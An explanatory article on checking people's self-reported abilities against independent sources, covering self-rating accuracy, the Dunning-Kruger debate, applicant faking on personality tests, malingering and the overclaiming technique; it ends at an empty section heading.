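# Checking Self-Reported Abilities Against Other Sources When the Stakes Are High

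## What does it mean to corroborate a claim about ability?

A self-report of ability is a statement by a person or an organisation about what it can do. Employers, insurers, licensing authorities and customers act on such statements daily, mostly because asking is easier than finding out by other means. Corroboration is support for a claim from a source whose errors are at least partly independent of the claimant's. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists, who have argued about how far to trust self-reports since at least the 1920s.

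Suppose an applicant for a data analyst job writes on the application form that she is an expert in data analysis. This is a self-report, and the employer can simply believe it. The employer can also phone a former colleague who worked beside her for two years. The colleague is an informant, meaning someone who has observed another person and describes what they saw. Another option is to set a work sample, such as giving her a file of untidy sales records and asking her to forecast next quarter's sales within two hours. This is a direct test because she performs the task herself, and the employer doesn't need to ask anyone how good she is.

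Researchers can judge whether a self-report is accurate only by comparing it with a criterion, a measure of actual performance. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, accept test scores, grades and the ratings of teachers or supervisors as criteria. These vary in quality, since a count of correct answers leaves the marker little discretion, while a supervisor's rating is an opinion and may reflect that person's stereotypes. Eid, Geiser and Koch (2025), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data*, caution that the match between a rating and a criterion shows accuracy only if the criterion is valid, and often nobody can prove that it is. For example, if the advertised job consists mostly of maintaining a database, testing applicants with a forecasting exercise could make a suitable applicant's honest claim look false.

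The claim also needs to be specific. As Zell and Krizan point out, people can define a broad ability in whatever way makes them look good. For example, a person may equate athleticism with the sports he is good at. An applicant who draws excellent charts but knows little statistics could sincerely call herself an expert in data analysis. If she instead says "I can fit a regression model and check its assumptions," she has less room to choose a favorable definition, and the colleague and the person who designs the work sample can assess the same skill.

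### What counts as an independent source

In the textbook chapter *Personality Data* (W. W. Norton), the psychologist David Funder sorts the evidence about a person into four kinds: what she reports about herself, what informants report, how her life has turned out, and what an observer sees her do. He wrote the list for personality, but it fits a job applicant well enough. Her degree certificate and previous job titles are life outcomes. Their great advantage is that an employer can verify them, but they have many causes besides skill. Competent analysts lose their jobs in a recession, and long service can bring a senior title. The list also helps classify interview answers, which employers may mistake for direct tests. An applicant who gives a good answer when asked how she would clean a messy file has described what she thinks she would do, which is closer to a second self-report.

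Each of these sources corroborates the claim only to the extent that it is independent. Eid and colleagues take their account of validation from the psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who in 1959 described it as "a confirmation by independent measurement procedures". The colleague's praise is only partly independent. He may know her work mainly from what she says about it in meetings. She also chose him, and people rarely ask for a reference from someone who thinks poorly of them, which W. W. Norton's chapter calls the "letter of recommendation effect". Two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong. How much an agreeing report should raise the employer's confidence in the claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

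Direct observation has the advantage that it does not rely on anyone's account of the ability. It costs more, though, and someone must still judge which tasks to set and how to score them.

### Two numbers for describing error

Researchers use "validity" to mean how closely reports track the criterion, and they usually express it as a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and about 0 when higher reports go with neither higher nor lower performance. In an invented example, five applicants rate their own skill out of 10 and then take the work sample, which the employer marks out of 100.

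| Applicant | Work-sample score | Candid rating | Rating if everyone adds 2 | Rating if only A and B inflate, by 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 60 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 70 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 80 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 60 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Correlation with score | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.70 |

When all five analysts rate themselves candidly, the correlation is 0.80, and the better analysts mostly give themselves higher ratings. If all five add two points, the correlation stays at 0.80. An employer who hires the person with the highest rating still gets E, but expects too much of her. If only A and B inflate their ratings, by five points each, the average rating is again 8, but the employer now hires A, who did worst. Eid and colleagues write that a correlation expresses relative agreement, such as agreement about rank order, and that two sets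 of ratings can correlate strongly without matching.

Paulhus and Vazire observe in *The Self-Report Method* that different researchers worry about different errors in self-reports. A survey researcher who wants to know how many people in a country can use a spreadsheet will get the wrong number even if everyone exaggerates equally. Someone choosing between individuals can tolerate equal exaggeration, but has to worry about people who exaggerate by different amounts.

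The standardised difference, written d, is the gap between two group averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If people who rate their skill anonymously average 6 out of 10, job applicants average 7, and the standard deviation in both groups is 2, then d is 0.5. With bell-shaped ratings, about 69 per cent of the applicants would then place themselves above the anonymous group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were alike. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare a shift on a five-point scale with one on a hundred-point scale. They cannot tell from d alone who exaggerated, or whether anyone did, since the applicants might really be better analysts than the people who answered anonymously.

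### Not knowing and not saying

The applicant's claim can be false because she does not know how good she is, or because she knows but misstates it. Paulhus and Vazire make the same distinction, writing that the validity of even a clearly worded question depends on the respondent's "willingness and ability" to provide the information. They call a flattering distortion self-deception if the person is unaware of it and impression management if she is aware of it. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, covers both. Faking is narrower and means deliberately distorting answers to obtain an outcome.

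People can be honest about their abilities and still be wrong, partly because some of the relevant information never reaches them. Managers may praise employees to keep them happy, for example, and the employees take the praise as evidence of skill. People also ignore or forget information they do have, or have so much of it that they rely on a simplified view of themselves. This can lead to overconfidence, which is the amount by which a person's predicted success rate exceeds their actual one. An applicant who honestly expects to solve nine out of ten problems but solves six is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

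The right remedy depends on why the self-report is wrong. Someone who does not know her own ability needs information, such as feedback on past work, a practice task before she answers, or a narrower question. Asking her to swear that her answer is true does not help, because she already believes it. Feedback does not help with someone who knows and conceals, and it can make matters worse by showing her more exactly what to hide. She may change her answer if a false one brings a smaller reward or a greater risk of exposure. Researchers like anonymity because it removes the reward, but an employer cannot hire an anonymous applicant. The former colleague can help in both cases. He can correct an applicant's ignorance if he saw something she missed, but he can correct concealment only if he does not share her interest in getting the job, which usually rules out a close friend.

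An employer who finds a large gap between the claim and the work sample still does not know which failure caused it. Drob, Meehan and Waxman (2009), in *Clinical and Conceptual Problems in the Attribution of Malingering in Forensic Evaluations*, similarly argue that assessment tools may detect that a person is feigning illness but cannot establish the person's incentive, intention or awareness. One failure can also turn into the other over time, since Paulhus and Vazire note that a person who repeats a flattering self-description often enough may come to believe it.

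### Claims that stakes push up or down

A setting has high stakes when the answer changes what the reporter gains or loses. The familiar pressure is to overstate one's ability, as when an applicant wants a job or a salesman wants a contract. This pressure can have little to do with how able the person is. Paulhus and Vazire give the example of a person who has just lost her job to downsizing. She has a motive to oversell herself that she would not have had a month earlier, and no employer could have predicted it from her skill or character. This matters wherever an organisation screens people by how they rate their own abilities, as US federal agencies have done in hiring.

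Stakes can also lead people to understate an ability. Malingering means intentionally faking or exaggerating symptoms for an outside gain, such as compensation or a disability benefit. When the symptom is a lost capacity, malingering is a false report of low ability. Once hired, the analyst may understate her spreadsheet skills to avoid maintaining everyone else's spreadsheets. A manufacturer has a similar reason to understate a machine's performance if stricter rules apply above a certain threshold.

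People with the same injury can overstate or understate their impairment, depending on what they want. Svete, Tindell and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice*, contrast claimants who overstate their impairment with people who try to look healthier than they are in fitness-for-duty assessments because they want to return to work or keep a driving licence. They also describe people who exaggerate their symptoms unconsciously, and so are sincere, unlike malingerers. People can therefore understate their abilities, as well as overstate them, either knowingly or unknowingly.

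The direction matters most for direct tests. The applicant cannot easily score above her ability on the work sample without cheating or getting help, but anyone can score below their ability by not trying. A poor result therefore proves little when the person benefits from it. Forensic psychologists use tests of effort, on which the strongest sign of faking is a score below chance. On fifty questions with two options each, someone who remembers nothing would get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets 12 right has almost certainly recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them, since guessing produces a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. Few people who fake score that low, and Svete and colleagues warn that a normal score on such tests does not rule out faking. Psychiatric Times also advises clinicians to compare the deficits a person claims with the abilities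 he shows during the interview or that informants have seen.

A language model (a program that generates text) can describe its own abilities, and its developer describes them too. Because the developer also trains the model, agreement between the two descriptions is not independent support.

### What a person can do and what a person tends to do

The former colleague may say that the applicant's work was careless, and the applicant may then produce an excellent forecast in the two-hour work sample. Both pieces of evidence can be accurate. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, trace the distinction between typical and maximum performance to the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Tests of maximum performance, which include ability tests, measure how well people do at their best, and the tester encourages them to earn the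 highest score they can. Measures of typical performance concern, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does". He gave the example of an employer who wants to know whether an employee stays polite when she is no longer on her best behaviour.

In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson list three conditions that make a situation one of maximum performance. The performers know that someone is evaluating them, they have accepted an instruction to try as hard as they can, and the task is short enough for them to stay focused. The work sample meets all three. The applicant's two years of working beside a colleague met none of them most of the time, and the applicant chose each day whether to make an effort, how much, and for how long. In theory, a short, evaluated task keeps everyone's motivation high, so the remaining differences between people mostly reflect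 ability. In practice, the two kinds of situation differ by degree, and an annual review or a visit from a client brings an ordinary week closer to maximum performance.

An employer therefore has to decide whether the job requires maximum or typical performance before choosing a check. Maximum performance may matter most for someone who will be called on in rare emergencies. A data analyst's everyday work probably matters more, and a colleague who has seen it can report what no two-hour exercise can show.

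The distinction also limits what an employer can conclude from research on high stakes. Most of that research concerns personality questionnaires, which ask about traits, or typical behaviour, such as whether the respondent is dependable, sociable or calm. A finding about how far people inflate their traits does not automatically hold for their abilities. Both kinds of self-rating are equally easy to inflate, but abilities are easier to check with a short test. Such a test can't settle whether a person is dependable, since nearly anyone can be dependable for two hours while someone watches. An applicant who claims to be an expert in data analysis, however, knows that the employer could ask her to analyse a file of sales records, and that prospect may restrain her claim. No similar prospect restrains a claim to be calm.

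## How well do people judge their own abilities when little depends on the answer?

Even people with little reason to exaggerate judge their own abilities only moderately well. Zell and Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones, on subjects including schoolwork, sport, medicine and office jobs. The correlation between how people rated their ability and how they performed averaged 0.29. Twenty-one of the 22 correlations lay between 0.09 and 0.39, and the other, for language skill, was 0.63. Zell and Krizan did not sort the studies by what participants stood to gain, so 0.29 is only an approximate baseline for low-stakes answers.

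Other reviews give similar figures. Mabe and West, whose 1982 review is one of the 22, also found a correlation of 0.29, from 55 studies. Their individual results had a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single study could easily find almost no self-insight or a good deal of it. For intelligence, Freund and Kasten (2012), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, estimated the correlation at 0.33 from 154 results in 41 studies. An update, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), estimates it at 0.30 from nearly 37,000 participants, but it reuses Freund and Kasten's data for studies up to 2010, so the two figures are not independent. A newer meta-analysis covering many kinds of tasks, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, gives 0.32.

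Some of the mismatch comes from unreliable tests, which lower the correlation even when people know their abilities perfectly. In ten meta-analyses that reported figures both with and without a correction for measurement error, Zell and Krizan found that the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, which is still far below 1.

### Why people judge some abilities better than others

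People judge their abilities more accurately when the question is narrow. Across seven meta-analyses that compared specific and global self-ratings, Zell and Krizan found an average correlation with performance of 0.28 for specific ratings and 0.18 for global ones. A basketball player's opinion of her free throws should therefore predict her free-throw shooting better than her opinion of her athletic ability does.

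The kind of task matters too, though the evidence is thinner. The correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.26 for unfamiliar ones, and 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for highly complex ones. Each of these comparisons rests on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They also found a higher correlation when researchers scored performance objectively (0.30) than when a supervisor or teacher judged it (0.22). People may not know their objectively scored abilities any better, though, because mistakes by supervisors and teachers also lower the correlation.

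Language learners probably judge their ability well because they get so much feedback. Someone who orders lunch in Spanish finds out within seconds whether the waiter understood. It is also fairly clear what counts as knowing a word, so learners can't easily choose a definition that flatters them. Nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether he is lying, are at the other extreme, with a correlation of 0.09. People make such judgments constantly but rarely learn whether they were right. Feedback may also explain why both reviews of intelligence found that people judge their numerical ability best. People get regular practice and correction with numbers, for example when they split a restaurant bill, but few get the same for rotating shapes in their heads.

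However, the figure of 0.63 for language is probably too high. It comes from a 1998 meta-analysis of 60 correlations. Li and Zhang, in *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Assessment and Language Performance in Language Testing and Assessment*, pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found a correlation of 0.466. The correlation also depended on how researchers asked, including whether they gave learners rating criteria or training and how many questions they used. Better questionnaires may therefore explain part of the higher correlations in language research.

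Zell and Krizan found that people judge their abilities only slightly more accurately just after taking a test than before it. Self-ratings correlated with performance at 0.29 when made afterwards and 0.27 when made beforehand. They suggest that people interpret the experience through what they already believe about themselves, so someone with a low opinion of her ability finds the test harder than a confident person with the same score. The newer meta-analysis did find that timing mattered, so the question is not settled.

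### What a correlation of 0.29 is worth in a decision

Suppose a manager wants the best quarter of a large workforce for a project and picks the quarter who rate themselves highest. If self-ratings and performance both follow a bell-shaped distribution and correlate at 0.29, about 38 of every 100 people she picks will be in the top quarter by performance, and about 14 will be in the bottom quarter. Picking at random would put 25 in the top quarter. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

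| Ability | Correlation | Top performers among 100 people who rate themselves in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship at all | 0 | 25 |
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 29 |
| Average of the 22 meta-analyses | 0.29 | 38 |
| Language, from Li and Zhang | 0.47 | 46 |
| Language, from the 1998 meta-analysis | 0.63 | 56 |

By the same calculation, the manager also misses 62 of every 100 top performers because they rate themselves too low for her to pick them. If she instead compares two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher self-rating will be the better performer about 59 times in 100.

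A manager who has only a self-rating should treat it as weak evidence and assume that the person is closer to average than she claims. Someone whose self-rating is two standard deviations above average, higher than those of about 98 per cent of her colleagues, can be expected to perform only 0.58 standard deviations above average, or better than about 72 per cent of them.

### Ranking people and estimating their level

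The manager can use these calculations to judge how well self-ratings rank people, but not whether people rate themselves too highly overall. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes a 2022 study in which women underestimated their intelligence by more than six IQ points, yet their estimates correlated with their scores as well as men's did. Self-ratings would therefore have worked as well for ranking women against other women as for ranking men against other men, but ranking everyone together could have put women too low.

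To study whether people rate themselves too high or too low, researchers have mostly asked them to compare themselves with others. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found that people strongly tend to rate themselves above the average person. Most of this research concerns personality traits, for which the average self-rating was 0.89 standard deviations above the rating for an average peer. For abilities the gap was 0.51, enough for about 70 per cent of people to consider themselves better than average if ratings are bell-shaped. In *Do opinion leaders know more?*, a German survey of 2,022 people, about 70 per cent believed they had beaten at least half the population on a short quiz about agriculture.

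The estimate for abilities is less certain than the one for traits. Journals may prefer to publish studies that find the effect, and when Zell and colleagues assumed this bias was severe, the gap for abilities fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The gap also depends on how hard the ability is. In seven samples that rated both easy and hard abilities, people placed themselves 1.10 standard deviations above average on the easy ones and 0.52 below average on the hard ones. This is probably because people consider how well they do something but not how well others do it. Most people know that they juggle badly, for example, but overlook that nearly everyone else does too.

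A wish to impress the researcher does not seem to explain the bias. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people bet money that they would outperform others, and in which paying people for accurate predictions did not remove it.

Overestimation can be small when people predict their own score rather than their rank. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, asked 665 economics students in Moscow, halfway through a statistics exam, to predict their grade, and offered a bonus point to anyone who came within three points. The average prediction was 38.6 out of 100 and the average grade was 39.8. Students overestimated their grades by about five points in 2017, when the exam seems to have been unusually hard, and underestimated them by three to four points in the other three years.

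The average prediction can be accurate even when individual errors are large. In the Moscow data, the differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of about 13 points. In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), where the average test score was about 13 points, some participants overestimated their scores by up to 16 points and others underestimated theirs by up to 10. Overall, 55.5 per cent overestimated, and the rank correlation between predictions and scores was 0.24.

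### Are the least able people the worst judges of themselves?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logical reasoning and grammar, asked them how well they had done, and divided them into quarters by their scores. According to the summary in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), the bottom quarter placed themselves on average at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning explained this overestimation, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, by arguing that people need the same skill to do a task well and to notice when they have done it badly. For example, a student who does not know a rule of grammar cannot see that he has broken it.

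Krueger and Mueller objected in 2002 that the pattern would appear even if weak students were no worse than others at judging themselves. They attributed it to regression to the mean and people's tendency to consider themselves better than average. Because self-ratings track performance only weakly, a group selected for its very low scores will have self-ratings much closer to the average. The better-than-average tendency then raises the self-ratings of every group. Together, these effects make the bottom quarter overestimate itself a lot and the top quarter underestimate itself by less.

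An article in Fortune (2023) describes an extreme case in which researchers invented 1,154 people and gave them random test scores and random self-rankings. Because the self-rankings were unrelated to the scores, people in each quarter of the score distribution ranked themselves near the 50th percentile on average. Those in the bottom quarter actually averaged about the 12th percentile, so they appeared overconfident by about 37 points.

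Among real people, the lowest performers make almost the same error. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* found that the lowest quarter of performers overestimated themselves by 37 percentile points and the highest quarter underestimated themselves by 20. If the two groups stood near the 12th and 88th percentiles, they placed themselves near the 50th and 68th. So the best performers rated themselves higher than the worst, but by much less than they should have. These averages fit both the critics' account and Kruger and Dunning's, so they cannot settle the dispute.

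Magnus and Peresetsky offer another statistical explanation, based on the limits of exam scores. A student who usually scores 95 can't predict much more than that but can predict much less, and the reverse is true near zero. They conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact because a model with these limits reproduces their data almost perfectly. But to fit that well, the model needs prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, more than twice that of their students' actual errors. The limits probably explain only part of the pattern.

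Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied to critics with several kinds of evidence. One problem with the original method is that a good student who has a bad day can score in the bottom quarter and also appear to have overestimated herself. Feld and colleagues avoided this by sorting economics students by their grades in earlier courses, and found a smaller effect. This answers the objection about bad days but not the objection that everyone judges themselves poorly. If all students guess that they are slightly above average, the weakest will be the furthest off however well the researcher measures their skill.

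Dunning also mentions a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed, only three realised it before seeing a video of their performance. This would also happen if almost every student simply assumed that she had passed. A better test is whether weak performers are worse than strong ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen and colleagues gave logic and grammar quizzes to more than 3,500 people in each of two studies. In the model that best predicted participants' self-assessments, weak performers were worse at telling which of their answers were right.

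The newest evidence supports the Dunning–Kruger theory's claim that people who know less are worse at telling which of their answers are right, but not the popular image of them as highly confident. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, gave 537 British adults 30 questions on biology and probability and asked how confident they were in each answer. People who knew more were much more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while people who knew less were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. But people who knew less were also less confident overall, with a correlation of 0.26 between knowledge and confidence. They seem to have known that their knowledge was weak without knowing which answers were wrong. The experiment leaves open whether they were still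 too confident for the number of questions they got right.

Other researchers have looked for an extra error among the least able, beyond what regression and general self-flattery would produce. If those two explained the whole pattern, self-ratings should rise with ability along a roughly straight line, with errors of about the same size at every level. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, tested this for intelligence and found little sign of an extra error. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, disputes their claim that people mispredicted their intelligence equally across the whole range. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, describes the remaining effect as negligible and limited to a small segment of the population.

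On balance, the least able seem somewhat worse at spotting their own mistakes, but this probably explains only a small part of how far they overestimate themselves. Most of it comes from the weak self-knowledge that nearly everyone shares. As Dunning points out, though, the overestimation is real whatever causes it. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or worse on an exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+. The best students still expected more than the worst, so by asking, their teachers could have learned something about who needed help but very little about how much they needed.

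### What self-ratings remain good for

Asking people to rate themselves takes almost no effort, so a self-rating can be worth having even when it is weak evidence. A language school can use one to decide which placement test to give a new student first, because a wrong choice wastes only a little time and the test will correct it. The school will learn more by asking whether she can follow a telephone call in Spanish than by asking how good her Spanish is. It can also expect a fairly candid answer, because she gains nothing by landing in a class that is too hard for her, whereas a job applicant who exaggerates may gain a salary.

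Self-ratings can also be useful because they differ from test scores. Freund and Kasten suggest that they give career counsellors information about how a person sees herself that a test doesn't provide. People choose courses and careers partly by what they believe they can do, and Zell and Krizan note that those who underrate themselves may never attempt work they would succeed at. If a student does well on a mathematics test but rates her own mathematics as poor, the counsellor should judge her ability by the test, but he still needs the self-rating to understand why she hasn't applied for an engineering degree.

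## What changes when the answer decides a job or a benefit?

A job applicant who overstates her data analysis skills may get the job, and a claimant who overstates a memory problem may receive a pension. High stakes therefore add deliberate distortion to the honest misjudgment already in self-ratings. Researchers know more about how this works on personality questionnaires than in claims of ability.

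### Motive, skill and opportunity

Psychologists often explain faking with expectancy theory, which Victor Vroom set out in 1964. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) applies the theory to job applications. A person is most likely to fake if she wants the job, thinks a flattering answer will improve her chances, and is confident that she can give one. Besides this motivation, she needs the skill to work out which answer the employer would like and a question that lets her give it.

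An analyst who already has a better offer has little motive to fake her abilities. One who misreads the advertisement may boast about her charts to an employer who wants someone to maintain a database. If the employer relies on a supervised work sample, an analyst has almost no opportunity to fake, because she can't forecast sales without knowing how, however much she wants the job.

People's motives seem to affect how they describe themselves a good deal. In one experiment, 398 online workers filled in a personality questionnaire for research. Three months later, 201 of them applied for a well-paid task that involved checking text for inconsistencies, after reading that the employer wanted perfectionists. This time they inflated their answers about diligence and perfectionism, and the workers who most wanted the task inflated their answers the most.

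Skill has a smaller but visible effect. Across 66 studies with 46,265 people, those with higher cognitive ability described themselves as having more desirable personalities when they were applying for something, but not otherwise. If clever people really were more conscientious, the link should also appear when nothing is at stake. The link is weak among real applicants, with correlations of about 0.08 to 0.15 depending on the trait, and somewhat stronger in laboratory studies, where the researcher gives everyone the same strong reason to fake.

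### How far applicants inflate their traits

The simplest way to measure inflated self-ratings is to compare applicants with non-applicants. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues pooled 33 such studies in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006). Applicants rated themselves higher on conscientiousness (d = 0.45) and emotional stability (d = 0.44), but only slightly higher on openness (d = 0.13) and extraversion (d = 0.11). If scores follow a bell curve, about 67 per cent of applicants would score higher on conscientiousness than the average non-applicant.

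The traits that applicants inflated most depended on the job. They were different for sales jobs, for example, which suggests that people exaggerate the traits they think the employer wants. The gaps were also smaller than in experiments where researchers tell people to make themselves look as good as possible. Those experiments show how much people can fake, and real applicants apparently fake much less.

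Some of the gap between applicants and non-applicants could be real, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs. Researchers can rule this out by testing the same people twice, once as applicants and once when little depends on the answer. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, combined 20 such studies and still found moderately higher scores when the stakes were high. The difference was larger when people answered as applicants first. Perhaps people who have already answered candidly remember their answers and are reluctant to contradict them.

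Inflated answers hurt an employer mainly when some applicants inflate more than others, because that changes how they rank. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, found that the ranking does become somewhat less accurate. Personality scores correlated with the outcomes they were meant to predict at 0.17 in low-stakes settings, such as surveys of current employees, and at 0.13 among applicants. In matched samples the gap was much wider, 0.27 against 0.12. An employer who hires the top-scoring quarter of candidates would get about 37 top-quarter performers in every 100 hires at a correlation of 0.27 and about 30 at 0.12, compared with 25 if the employer chose at random.

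Loy and colleagues attribute the loss to faking. The matched comparison supports this explanation better than the unmatched one does, because the two sets of studies in the unmatched comparison may differ in other ways, such as the jobs they cover.

These figures are all for traits and would need adjusting before being applied to abilities. Applicants may exaggerate their abilities less if they expect a work sample. But if they know the employer will rank them by self-rated skill and never check, they may exaggerate their abilities more than any trait.

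### Claiming to know things that do not exist

To measure exaggeration of ability directly, researchers need to offer people a claim that cannot be true. In 1984 Anderson, Warner and Spencer asked job applicants how much experience they had with a list of tasks, some of which the researchers had invented. Nearly half of the applicants claimed experience with at least one invented task. According to Dunlop and colleagues, this study and two others found that people who made such claims did worse on objective tests of performance. An employer who relied on applicants' own reports would therefore be misled most about those with less of the skill.

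The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and his colleagues developed a similar method for knowledge, called the overclaiming technique. People rate how familiar they are with each name or term on a list, where most items are real and a few are made up. A list of historical events might include the eruption of Vesuvius and a "Troisdorf catastrophe" that never happened. Claiming to know a real item counts as a hit, and claiming to know a made-up one counts as a false alarm.

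The researcher uses both rates to separate knowledge from exaggeration. A z value is a percentage converted into its position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Accuracy, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and it rises when a person claims real items and rejects bogus ones. (d′ is unrelated to the standardised difference d.) The overclaiming score is the average of the two z values, and it rises when a person claims more items, both real and bogus. The table shows three invented applicants for the data analyst job who rated their familiarity with statistical methods.

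| Applicant | Real methods claimed | Bogus methods claimed | Accuracy (d′) | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| G | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| H | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

An employer who listed only real methods would rate F and G equally and put H last. When the list includes bogus methods, G claims nearly everything on it, and H seems to know more than G. Some researchers measure exaggeration by the false-alarm rate alone, which would treat F and H alike.

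Studies disagreed for years about whether overclaiming reveals faking by applicants. Dunlop and colleagues noticed that the topics people were asked about might explain the disagreement. In a 2011 experiment, people who imagined applying to a university exaggerated their knowledge of academic topics, and those who did so also tended to fake elsewhere. A 2015 experiment also used academic topics, but participants imagined applying for a job in a shop, where they would not expect knowledge of obscure academic terms to help them. In that experiment, exaggeration was barely linked to faking.

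Dunlop and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulated selection exercise with 252 participants, who each answered once honestly and once as an applicant. Compared with their honest answers, participants exaggerated more on a list relevant to the job than on an irrelevant one. In another experiment, 259 people completed one assessment for research and one for selection. They overclaimed more in the selection assessment, and those who overclaimed there were more likely to misbehave after being selected. Among 519 real applicants for firefighting jobs, those who overclaimed knowledge relevant to firefighting tended to show other signs of faking, although Dunlop and colleagues acknowledge that each of those signs is an imperfect measure.

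A false alarm doesn't prove that an applicant lied, because she may sincerely think she has heard of a bogus method whose name resembles a real one. Some studies also link overclaiming to overconfidence when nothing is at stake. In the experiments, the evidence of faking is that the same people claimed more when they were competing for selection. An employer who sees only the application can't make that comparison. He can reasonably give less weight to G's other claims, but he should not accuse her of fraud. He also has to keep the bogus items secret, since applicants who learn of them can avoid claiming them.

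### Does exaggeration reflect a useful skill?

Some psychologists think employers should worry less about faking, or even welcome it. Tett and Simonet (2021) disagree, but they describe the argument in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*. The argument is that a person who gives the answer an employer wants has understood a social situation and adapted to it, which many jobs require every day. John Hollenbeck gives the example of a Disney employee who has to keep smiling while children stamp on his feet. Kevin Murphy is more concerned about applicants who cannot tell when the situation calls for a flattering answer. On this view, exaggerated scores might predict performance as well as honest ones, or better.

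Supporters also cite a 2007 study in which rejected applicants took the same personality test again six months later. Their scores barely rose, although rejection had given them a reason to try harder. The psychologist Robert Hogan and his colleagues concluded that people always present themselves as they wish others to see them, so faking does not matter. But the applicants wanted a job both times, so they may have exaggerated equally on each test. The study cannot show how they would have answered if no job had depended on it.

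If faking reflects a useful skill, people who fake should perform better. The experiment with online workers offers some support, because application scores predicted task performance better among those who had inflated their answers a lot. But Donovan, Dwight and Schneider (2014) studied real recruits who took the same assessment when they applied and again for training after they were hired, and found that those who had scored much higher as applicants performed worse on the job. Loy and colleagues' result also counts against the argument, which implies that applicants' scores should predict at least as well as scores from people with nothing to gain.

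The link with cognitive ability shows that the argument is partly right. But with a correlation of 0.15 or less, a flattering personality profile is a very poor intelligence test, and an employer who wants clever staff can give applicants a real one. Tett and Simonet make a related point about what a score means. Suppose an employer hires wedding planners for their conscientiousness. If a high score may mean either that the applicant is careful or that she guessed what the employer wanted, the employer no longer knows which trait he is selecting for, even if the scores predict something.

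The argument is even weaker for claims of ability. Skill at impressing people may help a salesman, but it does not help an analyst use a statistical method they only claimed to know.

### Warnings and requests for detail

An employer can try to prevent exaggeration instead of detecting it. One way is to use a forced-choice format, which makes people choose between equally flattering answers. A cheaper way is to warn applicants that someone will check their answers and that false ones will count against them. In a 2003 review, Dwight and Donovan found that warnings lowered scores by about 0.23 standard deviations on average, and that they worked best when they mentioned both detection and its consequences. That reduction is about half the inflation that Birkeland and colleagues found for conscientiousness, though the two figures come from different studies.

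A warning is more credible if someone could check the answer. *Tell Me Some More* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2012) calls an item verifiable if an independent source, such as a school record or a former manager, could confirm it. An applicant's average college grade is verifiable, but how often she has looked for a new way to complete an assignment is not. Giving a false grade also requires a definite lie, and some earlier research suggests that applicants are more willing to exaggerate than to lie outright.

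The employer can also ask for supporting detail, which works against both honest mistakes and deliberate exaggeration. An applicant who says she has attended five training events in the past five years must then list them. If she miscounted, she may remember only three as she writes and correct her answer. If she knew there were only three, she has to invent two more to support her claim, and the employer could check them.

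In earlier studies with students and paid volunteers, asking for detail lowered scores on questions about past experience by 0.70 to 0.80 standard deviations. But these participants had nothing to gain from a high score and may have claimed less to avoid writing more. Levashina and colleagues therefore studied 16,304 people applying for real jobs, who had good reason to make the effort, and found that asking for detail still lowered scores. The size of the drop depended on whether the item could be verified, which the researchers attribute to applicants expecting to have to answer for what they wrote. People with better verbal ability gained a small advantage, so an employer who needs detail should avoid rewarding good prose.

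Lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, because a modest applicant with a poor memory for events may lose points she deserved. Even so, a list of five named events gives the employer something to verify, unlike a rating of 5 out of 5.

### How US federal agencies ranked applicants by their own ratings

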